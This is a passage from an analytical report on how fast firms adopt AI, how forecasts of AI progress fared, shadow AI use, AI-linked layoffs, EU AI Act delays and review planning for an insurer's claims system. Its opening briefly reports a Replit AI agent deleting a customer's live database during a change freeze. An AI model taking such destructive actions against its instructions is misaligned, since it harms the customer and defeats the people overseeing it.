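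News editors select failures too, and they prefer spectacular ones. In July 2025 an AI agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a customer's live database during a freeze on changes. In February 2026 the security firm Wiz found that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had exposed 1.5 million access tokens. A claims assistant that handlers stop using after a month doesn't make the news because it hurts nobody, yet poor acceptance by users was one of the main reasons firms gave up expert systems in the 1980s. A board that learned about AI from the news would therefore worry about incidents like these and spend too little time asking whether the handlers want the system.

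Michels and colleagues acknowledge that they stopped collecting failures once they had established a pattern, so their cases show that such failures happen but not how often. They also suggest that security incidents may be the most common outcome for software that people build by prompting an AI, but data from one of their own sources suggest otherwise. The security firm RedAccess found about 380,000 publicly accessible items made with such AI tools, of which about 5,000, or 1.3%, contained sensitive corporate data. RedAccess could calculate this rate because it started from a list of all the items it could find, though it counted only one kind of security failure and has an incentive to find problems.

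### What a usable record needs

Somebody would have to list each deployment on the day the project starts, before anyone knows how it will end. The entry should state a specific outcome to check, for example that handlers will be using the system on at least half of household claims two years after launch. Somebody other than the vendor then has to go back on that date and record whether it happened, including for systems that no longer exist.

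The sepsis study meets much of this standard for one product. Wong and colleagues analysed consecutive patients from when each site switched on the new model, applied the same definition of sepsis everywhere, and kept the old model running silently for comparison. But the study covers only four health systems, all with staff able to do this kind of research, and it measures accuracy rather than whether the hospitals kept the tool.

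Outside evaluators also need the right to publish. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had at least secured the right to tell readers this. An insurer that wants an honest record of its claims system could put a similar clause, preferably a stronger one, in the vendor's contract.

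The Dutch government's algorithm register and Britain's published records of public-sector algorithmic tools mainly describe what a system does and who is responsible for it. US federal agencies publish inventories of their AI uses that include a project's stage, with "retired" as one option, so a researcher could follow a system from one year's list to the next. None of these is a check on whether a system met a goal the agency had set beforehand. Census panels, like those behind the studies of American factories and Spanish robots, follow firms whether or not their projects succeed, but they don't record individual deployments.

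Usage logs could supply some of the missing outcome data without relying on anyone's opinion. Young proposes classifying teams by how deeply they use an AI system, with published thresholds for each stage. He has tested the method only on simulated workers, so nobody knows yet whether the stages predict which deployments last.

The insurer would learn more from an incomplete register than from a long list of success stories. Suppose an industry body lists 100 claims systems at launch and two years later can trace 80 of them, of which 20 are still in routine use. The survival rate among the 100 is then between 20%, if all the missing systems failed, and 40%, if they all survived.

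## How fast firms are taking up AI, and how forecasts of it have fared

Nobody keeps a register of companies' AI use, so the insurer's directors have to use surveys, payment records and vendors' logs to judge how far other firms have got. For the last weeks of 2025, reputable American surveys put AI use at 18%, 41% and 78%. Any base rate also goes out of date sooner when use is changing faster.

### Why the surveys disagree

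The US Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to 200,000 businesses every two weeks from a pool of 1.2 million, so each business receives it every twelve weeks (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). Esposito and Zhang (2026) report in *AI and the Two Margins of Work* that 3.7% of employers used AI to produce goods or services in September 2023 and 10% did by October 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI use in any business function. The share under the new question started at 17% and reached 24% by October 2026.

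Reported AI use rose from 10% to 24% in a year, but half of that 14-point rise came when the survey question changed. An insurer that used AI only to draft job advertisements could have truthfully answered no in October 2025 and yes in November. Under the new question, use grew by about 40% in eleven months.

The Census figure gives every firm equal weight, whatever its size. According to Willison, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI by October 2026, compared with 23.8% of those with 20 to 49. The larger firms are the better comparison for the insurer.

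The 18%, 41% and 78% come from *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve economist's note. The 18% is the Census share of firms using AI, the 41% is the share of workers who said they used generative AI for their jobs, and the 78% comes from an Atlanta Fed survey of senior executives. The consultant Brown (2026) points out in *Every AI Adoption Number Is True* that the Atlanta survey weights firms by headcount, so a large company that uses AI anywhere adds all its employees to the total.

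Suppose a town has 99 shops with ten staff each and one insurer with 1,010. Only the 100 people in the insurer's claims department use AI. Then 1% of the town's firms use AI, firms that use AI employ about half of the town's workers, and 5% of the workers use AI themselves.

Weighting explains only part of the gap. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, weights the Bureau's survey by employment and gets 32%, still far below 78%. The rest of the gap probably comes from how the questions are worded and who answers them. Surveys of executives tend to give high figures. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms were using AI.

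Payment records don't rely on survey answers. By September 2026 more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product, according to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). But the data come from Ramp, a corporate-card company whose customers may well be quicker than most firms to buy software, and a payment doesn't show that anyone used the product.

Surveys of workers disagree less. Gallup's November 2026 report, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, found that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year. Surveys by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that the share of employed adults using generative AI for their jobs rose from 33% in mid-2024 to 45% in the second quarter of 2026. The St. Louis Fed publishes their series on FRED as *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate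 for Work*.

The share then fell to 40.5% by August 2026, according to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which reports the same surveys. Each wave covers about 3,500 workers, so chance should seldom move the figure by more than two or three points between waves. The time of year doesn't obviously explain the fall either, because the share had risen over the previous summer.

A single decline is still weak evidence that AI use has peaked. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart of Census data that appeared to show AI use slowing at large companies. When Willison updated the chart a year later, use at firms of every size had risen steadily since February 2026.

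### Many users, few hours

Breadth of use is the share of firms or workers who use a tool at all, and intensity is how much of their work they do with it. Gallup's 53% measures breadth, so it includes people who have asked a chatbot only a question or two. Only 16% of employees used AI daily. TechSpot reported that this was up from 12% in the fall of 2025, so daily use grew proportionally faster than occasional use.

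The *GenAI Adoption Tracker* estimates that workers use generative AI for 5.3% of all work hours. For the 40.5% of workers who use it, this is about 13% of their hours, or roughly five hours in a 40-hour week. Users also reported savings equal to 2.1% of all work hours, so work that would have taken 7.4% of hours took 5.3%, a saving of about 28% on the work they did with AI. This saving is based on people's guesses about how long the work would otherwise have taken, and METR's trial with programmers showed how wrong such guesses can be.

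Executives use AI even less, averaging 1.5 hours a week in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues. Nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, likewise conclude that adoption is growing fast but most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) describes adoption as "widespread but shallow". The study showed each worker the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they did and which ones AI regularly helped with. According to Equitable Growth's summary of the study (2026), at least a fifth of the people who did a task used AI for it in more than 40% of the tasks. That share reached half for fewer than 3% of tasks and did not exceed 70% for any task.

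Two of the tasks resemble a claims handler's work. About 61% of people who read documents to gather technical information used AI for that task, one of the highest rates in the study. People who examine documents for accuracy and compliance used it much less than measures of AI's technical suitability had predicted. The economists mention privacy rules and the consequences of errors as likely obstacles. The insurer could therefore expect handlers to welcome a system that summarises claims more readily than one that checks them against the policy.

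Workers who had used AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks than newer users did. The economists think people learn from experience, which would mean that use will deepen as newcomers gain practice. But some of the difference may exist because the keenest people started first, in which case later starters will never use it as much.

In programming, researchers can measure how heavily people use AI without relying on surveys. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to recognise AI-written code and applied it to 80 million contributions to public projects. They estimated that AI wrote 30% of the Python functions that American contributors published by the end of 2024, up from nothing in 2020. AI raised the number of contributions these developers made by only about 2.4%. The figures are two years old, and AI's share of code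 is surely much higher now, but programming was already far ahead of other office work in using AI.

### What vendors' logs add

Vendors can see how much their customers use a product. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examines ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of the chatbot that OpenAI sells to organisations. It measures output in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model generates. Total output grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Output grew nearly fourfold among firms that had signed up by June 2025, so these firms accounted for about half of the total growth.

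AI use accelerated in early 2026 among both old and new customers. This suggests that something changed for all of them at once, such as the product itself. If use had accelerated only because deployments aged, the timing would have varied with when each firm joined. The pattern gives some support to the idea that an AI system can become more useful without any effort from the firm that owns it.

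But token counts don't measure useful work. Newer models may write longer answers to the same question, and a few heavy users can dominate the total. The data also cover a firm only while its workspace is active. If 40 of every 100 firms cancelled and the remaining 60 used the product 6.7 times as much, total output would still be up fourfold. The analysis of which employees use ChatGPT six months after adoption has survivorship bias because it covers only firms that were still active then. All the researchers were employees or paid contractors of OpenAI.

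Its customers aren't typical either. Among listed American companies, the median adopter had 2,934 employees and the median non-adopter had 424. Larger companies were more likely to adopt but used the product less per employee, as one would expect if they had bought it centrally and only some departments had taken it up.

Anthropic's data are closer to the insurer's project. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) examined businesses that connect their own software to the company's Claude models. In 77% of these uses, the business handed Claude a task to complete, as the insurer's claims system would. The share was about half for chatbot conversations. However, the 77% covers only traffic from firms that had already built something, so it doesn't show how many firms tried to build such a system or how many kept it.

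### When the clock starts

Appel and colleagues call the speed of AI adoption "unprecedented". Esposito and Zhang, who work at the AI company micro1, describe its spread at work as "fast but not without precedent". They disagree largely because they count from different starting dates.

Esposito and Zhang count time for each technology from its first usable product. For AI they choose GPT-2, a text-generating model that OpenAI released in February 2019. They also count from when a technology acquired a mass standard, such as the IBM PC in 1981 or ChatGPT in November 2022. The table shows both ways of counting alongside the comparison by Appel and colleagues.

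| Technology | From first usable product | From mass standard | Appel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1896: a tenth of factory power after 8 years | – | Over 30 years to get from cities to farm households |
| Personal computer | 1977: 25% of workers after 7 years, 46% after 16 | 1981: 25% after 3 years, 46% after 12 | 20 years to reach most homes |
| Internet | 1995: 42% of workers after 6 years | – | About 5 years to reach the level AI reached in 2 |
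| Generative AI | 2019: 45% of workers after 7 years | 2022: 45% after 3.5 years | 2 years |

AI reached the same level of use at work faster than the PC did, whether the count starts from the first product (seven years against 16) or from the product that became the mass standard (three and a half years against 12). The second comparison is close to the tracker's claim that AI took a third of the time.

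Whether AI has spread faster than the internet depends on the starting date. AI is level with the internet when counted from GPT-2 and takes little more than half as long when counted from ChatGPT. GPT-2 is a questionable start because it could write a passable paragraph but was almost useless to an office worker, whereas shops were selling computers in 1977. Counting from 2020, when OpenAI opened GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, to outside developers, gives six years, the same as the internet. ChatGPT's launch is closer to when ordinary workers could get the technology. By that standard AI has spread faster than the other three, although this uses the late date for AI and the early one for the internet.

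Appel and colleagues' figures mix farms, homes and employees. Electricity took decades to reach farms largely because somebody had to string wires to each one, so that delay is a poor guide to how long firms take to adopt software.

Cost is a more serious objection to all these comparisons. The cheapest IBM PC cost $1,565 in 1981, more than $5,000 in today's money, while anyone with a phone can open a free chatbot account. A firm that put a PC on a clerk's desk had usually decided that the clerk would spend much of the day using it. A worker can try a chatbot without the firm deciding anything, so 45% of workers using AI is a much weaker sign of commitment than 46% using a computer. AI also spreads over the computers and networks that firms spent 40 years installing. Appel and colleagues themselves attribute its speed partly to existing infrastructure and to people being able to use it without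 special training.

Cheap products do spread faster, and a forecaster estimating how many handlers will have tried a chatbot by next year should count on that speed. The objection matters when people use the same curve to forecast something expensive, such as the insurer's claims system. Firms have been slower than workers to take up AI. Seven years after GPT-2, 24% of firms used AI by the Census measure. Esposito and Zhang compare that figure with the share of workers who used computers seven years after the first PCs.

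### Forecasts of test scores and revenue

In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of AI predictions, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, were the furthest off, along with the public. AI experts did better, but their forecasts were still too slow. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

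| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome, as Todd counts it |
|---|---|---|
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 (*AI 2027*) | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
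| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours | Passed in April 2026 |

Todd thinks his forecast may err in the other direction, by being too high. His median forecast was $225 billion of revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026.

Other reviews also found that forecasts were too low, but not always by as much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviewed 38 resolved questions from a 2022 tournament and found that participants, especially superforecasters, had expected language models to score much lower than they did. But in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for the FrontierMath test was 40% and the actual score was 40.7%. Forecasters were also nearly right on another test, but 20 points too low on a test of hacking skills.

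These misses are related. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so many of his forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. When the faster trend continued, those forecasts all came out too low. The misses may therefore reflect one change of trend rather than a permanent bias, and the insurer's manager could easily overshoot by doubling every AI forecast to compensate.

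None of these quantities measures how many deployments succeed. A model that solves research-level mathematics may still go unused in a claims department. Revenue is a closer measure because it shows that somebody paid, but it rises just as much when a firm buys seats that its staff ignore as when it automates a process. In its first month, a pilot that a firm will later abandon can bring in as much money as one that it will keep. Revenue also combines consumer subscriptions with company spending.

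### Forecasts of use at work

Forecasts of actual use have done better. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked experts what share of American work hours generative AI would assist. The prediction-market page *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?* gives their median answers as 4% for 2025, 8% for 2027 and 18% for 2030. Todd puts the actual share at 5.7% at the end of 2025.

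The experts' estimate for 2025 was too low, which is odd because the share had already been about 4.1% in November 2024. But their forecast for 2027 may turn out to be too high. The tracker's figure for August 2026 is 5.3%, slightly below its figure for the end of 2025. If that figure is right, use has to grow by half by the end of 2027 to match the experts' forecast of 8%, and more than double to match Todd's forecast of 12%. Todd wrote that his figure could still be on track.

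The Census survey also asks firms whether they expect to be using AI in six months. Tina Highfill and Jon Samuels of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) compared the answers with what happened. According to BEA's *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, firms' forecasts were within two percentage points of actual use on average, though accuracy varied greatly between industries. Highfill and Samuels's paper, *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, describes a learning curve in which AI use grew more slowly than firms expected at first, then briefly faster, and recently at about the expected rate.

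A forecast within two percentage points is less impressive when only 4% of firms use AI. A fairer test is whether firms' forecasts beat an assumption of no change. TechInformed reports that in the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, and it grew by 14%. Starting from 3.7%, that means they expected a share of at least 4.6% and the actual share was 4.2%, so assuming no change would have been about as accurate. In the last quarter of 2025, by contrast, just over 20% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were. The share at the time was 17% or 18%, so assuming no change would have missed by at least three points.

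According to the version of Allen's note published by the Federal Reserve (2026), about 9% of firms planned at the start of 2025 to be using AI within six months, and use at the end of June matched those plans. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), the share of firms expecting to use AI ranged from 20% to 23% between December 2025 and May 2026. By October, the actual share was 24%.

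This good record doesn't mean the insurer can trust its own project plan. A firm that planned to use AI and didn't can cancel out one that had no plan and started anyway, so the total can be right while many individual forecasts are wrong. "Using AI" is also an easy goal, because a firm that is behind schedule with its claims system can still meet its forecast by buying one chatbot subscription. These forecasts also looked only six months ahead, while the board wants to know about two years from now.

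Highfill and Samuels also checked whether early adopters got what they wanted from AI, such as automating work or offering new products. They often found no clear link between a motive for adopting AI and an industry's later results, though their data were too coarse to rule one out.

### Signs that firms have moved past trials

The most direct evidence would be whether firms keep using AI. The Census Bureau surveys each business in its sample every twelve weeks, so it could calculate what share of the firms that reported using AI in one autumn still reported it a year or two later. The headline share can't show this, because it rises whenever more firms start using AI than stop. If 10% of firms stop each year and 17% start, the share rises by seven points.

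Vendors could publish the same figure for their customers if they kept cancelled accounts in the denominator. Chatterji and colleagues already record zero use for weeks when a firm had an active workspace but nobody used it. The share of paying customers with many such weeks would show how much reported adoption is unused software.

Data on how deeply firms use AI would also help. The Census working paper distinguishes AI use by the firm as a whole from use in particular business functions and in workers' tasks, so repeated surveys of this kind could show whether firms that began using AI in one department have extended it to others. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) scores the largest American companies on a rubric that distinguishes deep integration into business processes from lighter use. By its measure, adoption has more than quadrupled from 5% in 2022, mostly because of technology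 companies. Adoption by other firms has been slow but is speeding up.

The task figures from Bick and colleagues may be the best sign of whether employers have rebuilt their processes around AI. When use is up to each worker, some people doing a task use AI and others don't, which is the pattern in nearly all the tasks the study measured. When a firm makes AI part of a procedure, almost everyone who follows the procedure uses it. At an insurer that had built AI into claims handling, for example, nearly all handlers would use it to read claims. A rise across the economy in the number of tasks where more than 70% of workers use AI, from none today, would therefore be stronger evidence of routine deployment than another ten-point rise in the share of workers who have tried a chatbot.

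## How a wrong estimate of speed distorts risk and governance planning

The insurer's risk department has to decide this year how many people will check the company's AI systems next year and what rules they will apply. Both decisions depend on a guess about how fast the other departments will adopt AI.

If a company underestimates how quickly AI use will grow, employees use unapproved tools, reviewers can't keep up, and rules arrive after the harm. Much of that harm falls on customers, for instance when an employee pastes their bank details into a public chatbot or nobody checks a wrongly refused claim. If the company overestimates the speed, it may lay off employees it still needs, write rules for uses that never appear and sign contracts for systems it later drops. Shareholders bear the financial losses. Wasted money shows up in the accounts, while a wrongly refused claim may never come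 to light, so a board is likely to worry more about overestimating than underestimating.

Governments often hear the opposite advice. Sarma and colleagues set out the usual argument for preparing early for very capable AI. If it comes soon and nobody is ready, the harm could be severe, whereas testing facilities and trained staff keep their value even if it comes late. They also set out the objections that money spent on speculative scenarios can't go to present problems, that compliance costs favour large companies over start-ups, and that a planner can defend almost any precaution by pointing to a possible catastrophe. They favour measures that are useful however soon such AI arrives. For the insurer, a list of every AI system in use would qualify, but twenty extra reviewers would not.

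### Tools that nobody approved

Employees who can't get an approved AI tool often find their own. *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever* (Hale, 2026) reported in October that half of workers use unapproved tools every month. Other estimates range from a fifth to three quarters.

Lenovo surveyed 6,000 employees of large organisations and found that between a fifth and a third used AI outside the IT department's control, according to Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training*. The security firm BlackFog found that 49% of 2,000 British and American employees used unapproved tools, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed* (2026). Microsoft found that 71% of British employees had used unapproved consumer AI tools at work at some point, and that 51% did so every week. The careers site Resume Now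 found the highest figure in a May 2026 survey of 1,020 workers, 76% of whom used AI tools they had found themselves, according to Human Resources Director's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* (2026).

The 76% doesn't measure rule-breaking, because 41% of the same workers had received no tools, training or guidance from their employers and may have had no rule to break. The figures for regular use of unapproved tools are around half, but the companies behind them benefit commercially from high figures. BlackFog sells security software, and Microsoft sells an assistant that a worried employer could approve instead.

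A larger study, led by university researchers in collaboration with the accountancy firm KPMG, covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. Human Resources Director's *Workers admit to hiding use of AI in their work* reported that 57% of employees worldwide had hidden or not been open about their use of AI, and that 44% of Australian workers admitted to using it in ways that broke their employer's policies. These data are nearly two years old, but they suggest that the vendors didn't invent the problem.

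Providing an approved tool doesn't always stop employees from using unapproved ones. In a survey reported by the Journal of Accountancy, 52% of employees said their employer provided approved tools, but only 33% said the tools fully met their needs. Three quarters of those using unapproved tools admitted sharing possibly sensitive information with them, and 57% said their direct managers knew about their AI use. The insurer's claims managers may therefore know far more about AI use than its risk department does. An executive at the security firm Okta told Human Resources Director that bans drive employees to hide their use. This is plausible, though Okta has a commercial interest in the claim because it sells an alternative to bans.

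A risk department that bases its plan on the list of approved systems will probably get both the starting number and the growth rate wrong.

### An illustrative example of review load

Suppose the insurer has 10 AI uses, such as drafting letters or summarising claims, and somebody has to check each one regularly. The risk department plans for the number to double every 24 months, but it actually doubles every six. After t months:

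planned uses = 10 × 2^(t/24)

actual uses = 10 × 2^(t/6)

actual ÷ planned = 2^(t/8)

| Months | Planned uses | Actual uses | Actual ÷ planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 11.9 | 20 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 14.1 | 40 | 2.8 |
| 18 | 16.8 | 80 | 4.8 |
| 24 | 20 | 160 | 8.0 |

After 18 months, the insurer has eight times as many uses as it started with, but it planned for only 1.7 times as many. If each use needs 20 hours of review a month, the department has staff for 336 hours but needs 1,600. The reviewers can either check about a fifth of the work properly or rush through all of it, giving each item about a fifth of the time it needs. Rushing is more dangerous, because a reviewer who spends two minutes on a claim that needs ten still records it as reviewed.

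The load doubles relative to the plan every eight months. After six months, it is only 1.7 times the plan, and managers could easily blame the excess on a busy season and cover it with overtime.

Both growth rates have some basis in the adoption data. The share of American firms using AI has recently grown at a pace that would double it in about two years, while output from ChatGPT Enterprise's established customers nearly quadrupled in nine months. A planner who read only the first figure could assume a doubling time of 24 months. Neither figure counts AI uses within a firm, though, so the insurer would have to count its own.

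If the department made the opposite mistake, it would hire enough reviewers for 80 uses when it had only 17, and nearly four in five reviewers would have nothing to check. That would be expensive, but the insurer would notice quickly and could move the staff to other work.

### Jobs cut on a forecast

Many executives have already acted on the belief that AI will soon replace staff. *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential* (Davenport and Srinivasan, 2026), based on a December 2025 survey of more than 1,000 executives, found companies cutting jobs because of what AI might be able to do. According to The Work Forward's *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy*, in anticipation of AI, 39% had made low to moderate cuts, 21% had made large cuts and 29% were hiring less. Only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they had already put to use.

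Tom's Hardware compares the 2% with the 60% who had cut jobs in anticipation, but the 2% includes only large cuts. A fair comparison is with the 21% who made large cuts in anticipation, which is still about ten times as many.

Executives may also credit AI with cuts they would have made anyway. Gartner (2026) cautioned that broader economic conditions had influenced most recent reductions. According to CFO Brew, Gartner also found that most layoffs linked to AI were what it calls "repositioning", in which a company, usually in technology, shrinks older businesses to spend more on AI. Those companies don't necessarily expect AI to do the work of the people they dismiss.

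Workforce cuts at companies trying AI don't seem to have paid off reliably. Gartner surveyed 350 executives at companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, and 80% of those that had piloted AI or autonomous technology had reduced their workforce. The cuts had no correlation with higher returns, according to Angelo (2026). But the survey could easily have missed a modest effect, because it had so few companies that hadn't cut staff for comparison.

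In Fortune (2026), an academic describes a study of millions of job-satisfaction reviews, along with companies' financial results, AI investments and layoff announcements. The researchers concluded that layoffs attributed to AI damage employees' attitudes to AI and so offset the expected productivity gain. This mechanism is plausible and would matter to the insurer, whose handlers have to want to use the claims system. But companies in trouble tend to have both layoffs and unhappy employees, which makes cause and effect hard to separate.

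Some employers have reversed AI-led layoffs. Careerminds, a firm that helps companies with layoffs, surveyed 600 human resources professionals in February 2026. Of the organisations that had made AI-led layoffs, 32.7% had rehired for between a quarter and half of the lost roles, and 35.6% for more than half, according to Human Resources Director's *Businesses rush to rehire staff after regretted AI-driven cuts*. About half had begun rehiring within six months, and nearly a third said rehiring had cost more than the layoffs had saved, The HR Digest reported.

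Other surveys give lower figures. TechSpot describes several in which about a third of companies that had tried to replace workers with AI had rehired some of them or regretted the decision. Faisal Hoque's *AI Transformation Requires Redesigning Work, Not Cutting Roles* traces the often-repeated claim that 55% of employers regret AI layoffs to an April 2025 survey of 1,000 business leaders, in which the 55% covers only businesses that had laid people off because of AI. Gartner has forecast that half of the companies that blamed AI for job cuts will rehire by 2027.

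A company that rehires within six months of layoffs probably cut too soon, and its former employees lost months of wages. It may not have misjudged AI, though, since demand for its products may have recovered. Klarna's return to recruiting human agents is the best-known reversal.

A company can bet on AI more cheaply by delaying hiring. CFO Brew describes firms that keep a vacant post in the budget, delay filling it and reconsider every month. If the insurer expects its claims system to replace ten posts, it could leave posts empty as handlers retire and fill them again if the system does less than expected.

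Long contracts signed at the trial stage call for the same caution. The average company in S&P Global's survey scrapped 46% of its proofs of concept. If it had signed three-year contracts for them, it would still be paying for the systems it dropped.

### The European Union's moving dates

Legislators have to guess how fast a technology will spread and how fast they can prepare to regulate it. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that sifts job applications. Most of those duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment that came into force six days before that date, postponed them. The rules will now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028, a delay of a year.

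The stated reasons for the amendment are that the technical standards, official guidance and national authorities weren't ready, and that keeping the original date would raise costs without justification. These reasons have little to do with how fast companies were adopting AI. According to the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the European Commission requested the standards in May 2023 for April 2025, and later moved the deadline to August 2025. The standards bodies missed both dates. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

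Lawmakers had therefore overestimated how fast their own institutions would move and underestimated how fast AI would change. The Commission's 2021 proposal came before ChatGPT, and Parliament and the member states had to add a chapter on general-purpose models. The 2026 amendment also bans AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and its explanatory recitals cite the spread of such tools since the Act's adoption as a reason. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, more than two years after the Act was published and too late to help people whose images had already circulated.

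The delay also exempts more systems, because a high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin to apply stays exempt until its supplier significantly changes the design. Suppose that the number of such systems doubles every six months and none disappear. About 84% of the stand-alone systems on the market in December 2027 would then have arrived during the 16-month delay and would start out exempt. If the number doubled every 24 months, the share would be about 37%. AI suppliers change their products often, so many systems might soon lose the exemption, depending on whether switching to a new model counts as a significant change.

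Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticizes the amendment for the opposite reason. She thinks the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. In her view, the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and only give Brussels more time. Companies that had prepared for August 2026 also paid for work they could have postponed.

It is harder to show that the EU wrote rules for uses that never appeared, because nobody keeps a list of products that companies decided not to build. The closest documented case is the rule that every organisation that supplies or uses AI must ensure its staff understand it. The amendment requires organisations only to support their staff's learning, because the original rule was an excessive burden, particularly for smaller companies.

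The insurer's household claims system would probably fall outside the high-risk rules anyway, because for insurance the Act's list covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health policies. Moving the dates therefore makes little difference to a customer whose household claim the system wrongly refuses.

### Why risk needs its own reference class

Britain's Post Office began installing an accounting system called Horizon in 1999, eventually in more than 10,000 branches, and was still using a version of it 25 years later. Horizon was the remaining part of a benefits-payment project that the government abandoned in 1999. A forecaster who defined success as reaching production and staying there would have to count Horizon as a success.

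Errors in the Post Office's Horizon software could make it look as if money was missing from a branch. The Post Office held the sub-postmasters who ran the branches responsible, and prosecuted many of them for theft, fraud or false accounting. In the first volume of its final report (July 2025), the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry found that about 1,000 people were convicted with the help of Horizon data and that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal. Its chair, Sir Wyn Williams, concluded that Post Office employees knew or should have known that the software could make errors, but that the organisation "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

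Australia's Robodebt scheme used tax records to look for benefit overpayments. It spread a person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost their job and truthfully reported no income while on benefits. The scheme would treat them as having earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the 13 in which they earned nothing, and they would have to prove that they didn't owe the resulting debt.

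The Robodebt scheme greatly increased output. Officials had previously examined about 20,000 cases a year, and the automated system sent out about 20,000 letters a week. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called it "neither fair nor legal". The government had pursued more than 400,000 people for unlawful debts. The scheme eventually cost about A$565 million more than it saved, but much of that became apparent only after legal challenges forced the government to stop and refund the money, so a review of its finances in 2018 would have given little warning.

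Neither system used AI in today's sense, and two famous scandals aren't enough to estimate a base rate. But in both cases an organisation trusted a computer's output and left individuals to disprove it, which could easily happen again with AI claims systems. The harm would not have shown up in any of the reference classes built on budgets, adoption or profit.

A reference class for risk would count decisions and the people they affect, rather than deployments as a project class does. If the insurer decides 200,000 claims a year and its system wrongly refuses 1% of them, 2,000 customers lose money they are owed, even though the project file shows 99% accuracy. To estimate that error rate, the insurer would have to recheck a random sample of refusals, including those nobody appealed, since many customers will assume the computer is right.

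A clean safety record also means much less when a technology is spreading quickly, because harm takes time to come to light. The High Court ruled against the Post Office over Horizon's reliability in 2019, two decades after the system's launch. Suppose serious harm takes at least two years to emerge. If the number of AI systems doubles every six months and none are retired, 94% of those in use at any time are less than two years old, so the record of known harms covers at most the oldest 6%. If the number doubles every 24 months, the record covers at most half.

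### Oversight that doesn't depend on a date

According to Leaseurope, which represents leasing companies, the Commission originally proposed that the high-risk rules start once the standards were ready, with a backstop date in case they never were. The final law uses fixed dates, which are easier for companies to plan around, but the rules will start in December 2027 even if the standards bodies miss another deadline.

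Utah has tied its oversight of a medical AI to the number of patients it has treated. In October 2026 the state began a pilot that lets an AI from Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments from a short list of creams and other topical products without a doctor's visit. According to Becker's Hospital Review, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, then reviews decisions after they are made until the 500th patient. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

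Each of those 500 patients gets the same level of review whether they arrive in a month or a year, so the state doesn't need to forecast demand. But the sample size limits how much the reviewers can learn. If they find no serious errors among the first 100 patients, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from zero to about 3.6%. With none among 500, the upper limit is about 0.7%. A harm that affects one patient in 1,000 would have a 61% chance of not appearing among the 500. That chance of missing a harm may be acceptable for acne creams, but it wouldn't be for drugs that can kill.

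The insurer could copy the idea by having handlers approve the first several hundred payments of each type and then checking a fixed percentage of the rest. It should use a percentage because a fixed number of checks, such as 50 a week, would cover a smaller share of payments as the total grew.

The insurer could also recount its AI uses every three months and plan its review staff from the new figure. At the growth rates in the illustrative example, the load would never exceed 1.3 times the plan if new reviewers could start at once. If recruiting and training take six months, staffing will always be based on an old count, and the load will be between 1.7 and 2.2 times the plan. To close the rest of the gap, the insurer could refuse to start a new use until it has the staff to check it. That limit works however fast AI use grows, but it also gives departments a reason to hide their uses,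 so the insurer would have to approve simple, low-risk ones quickly.
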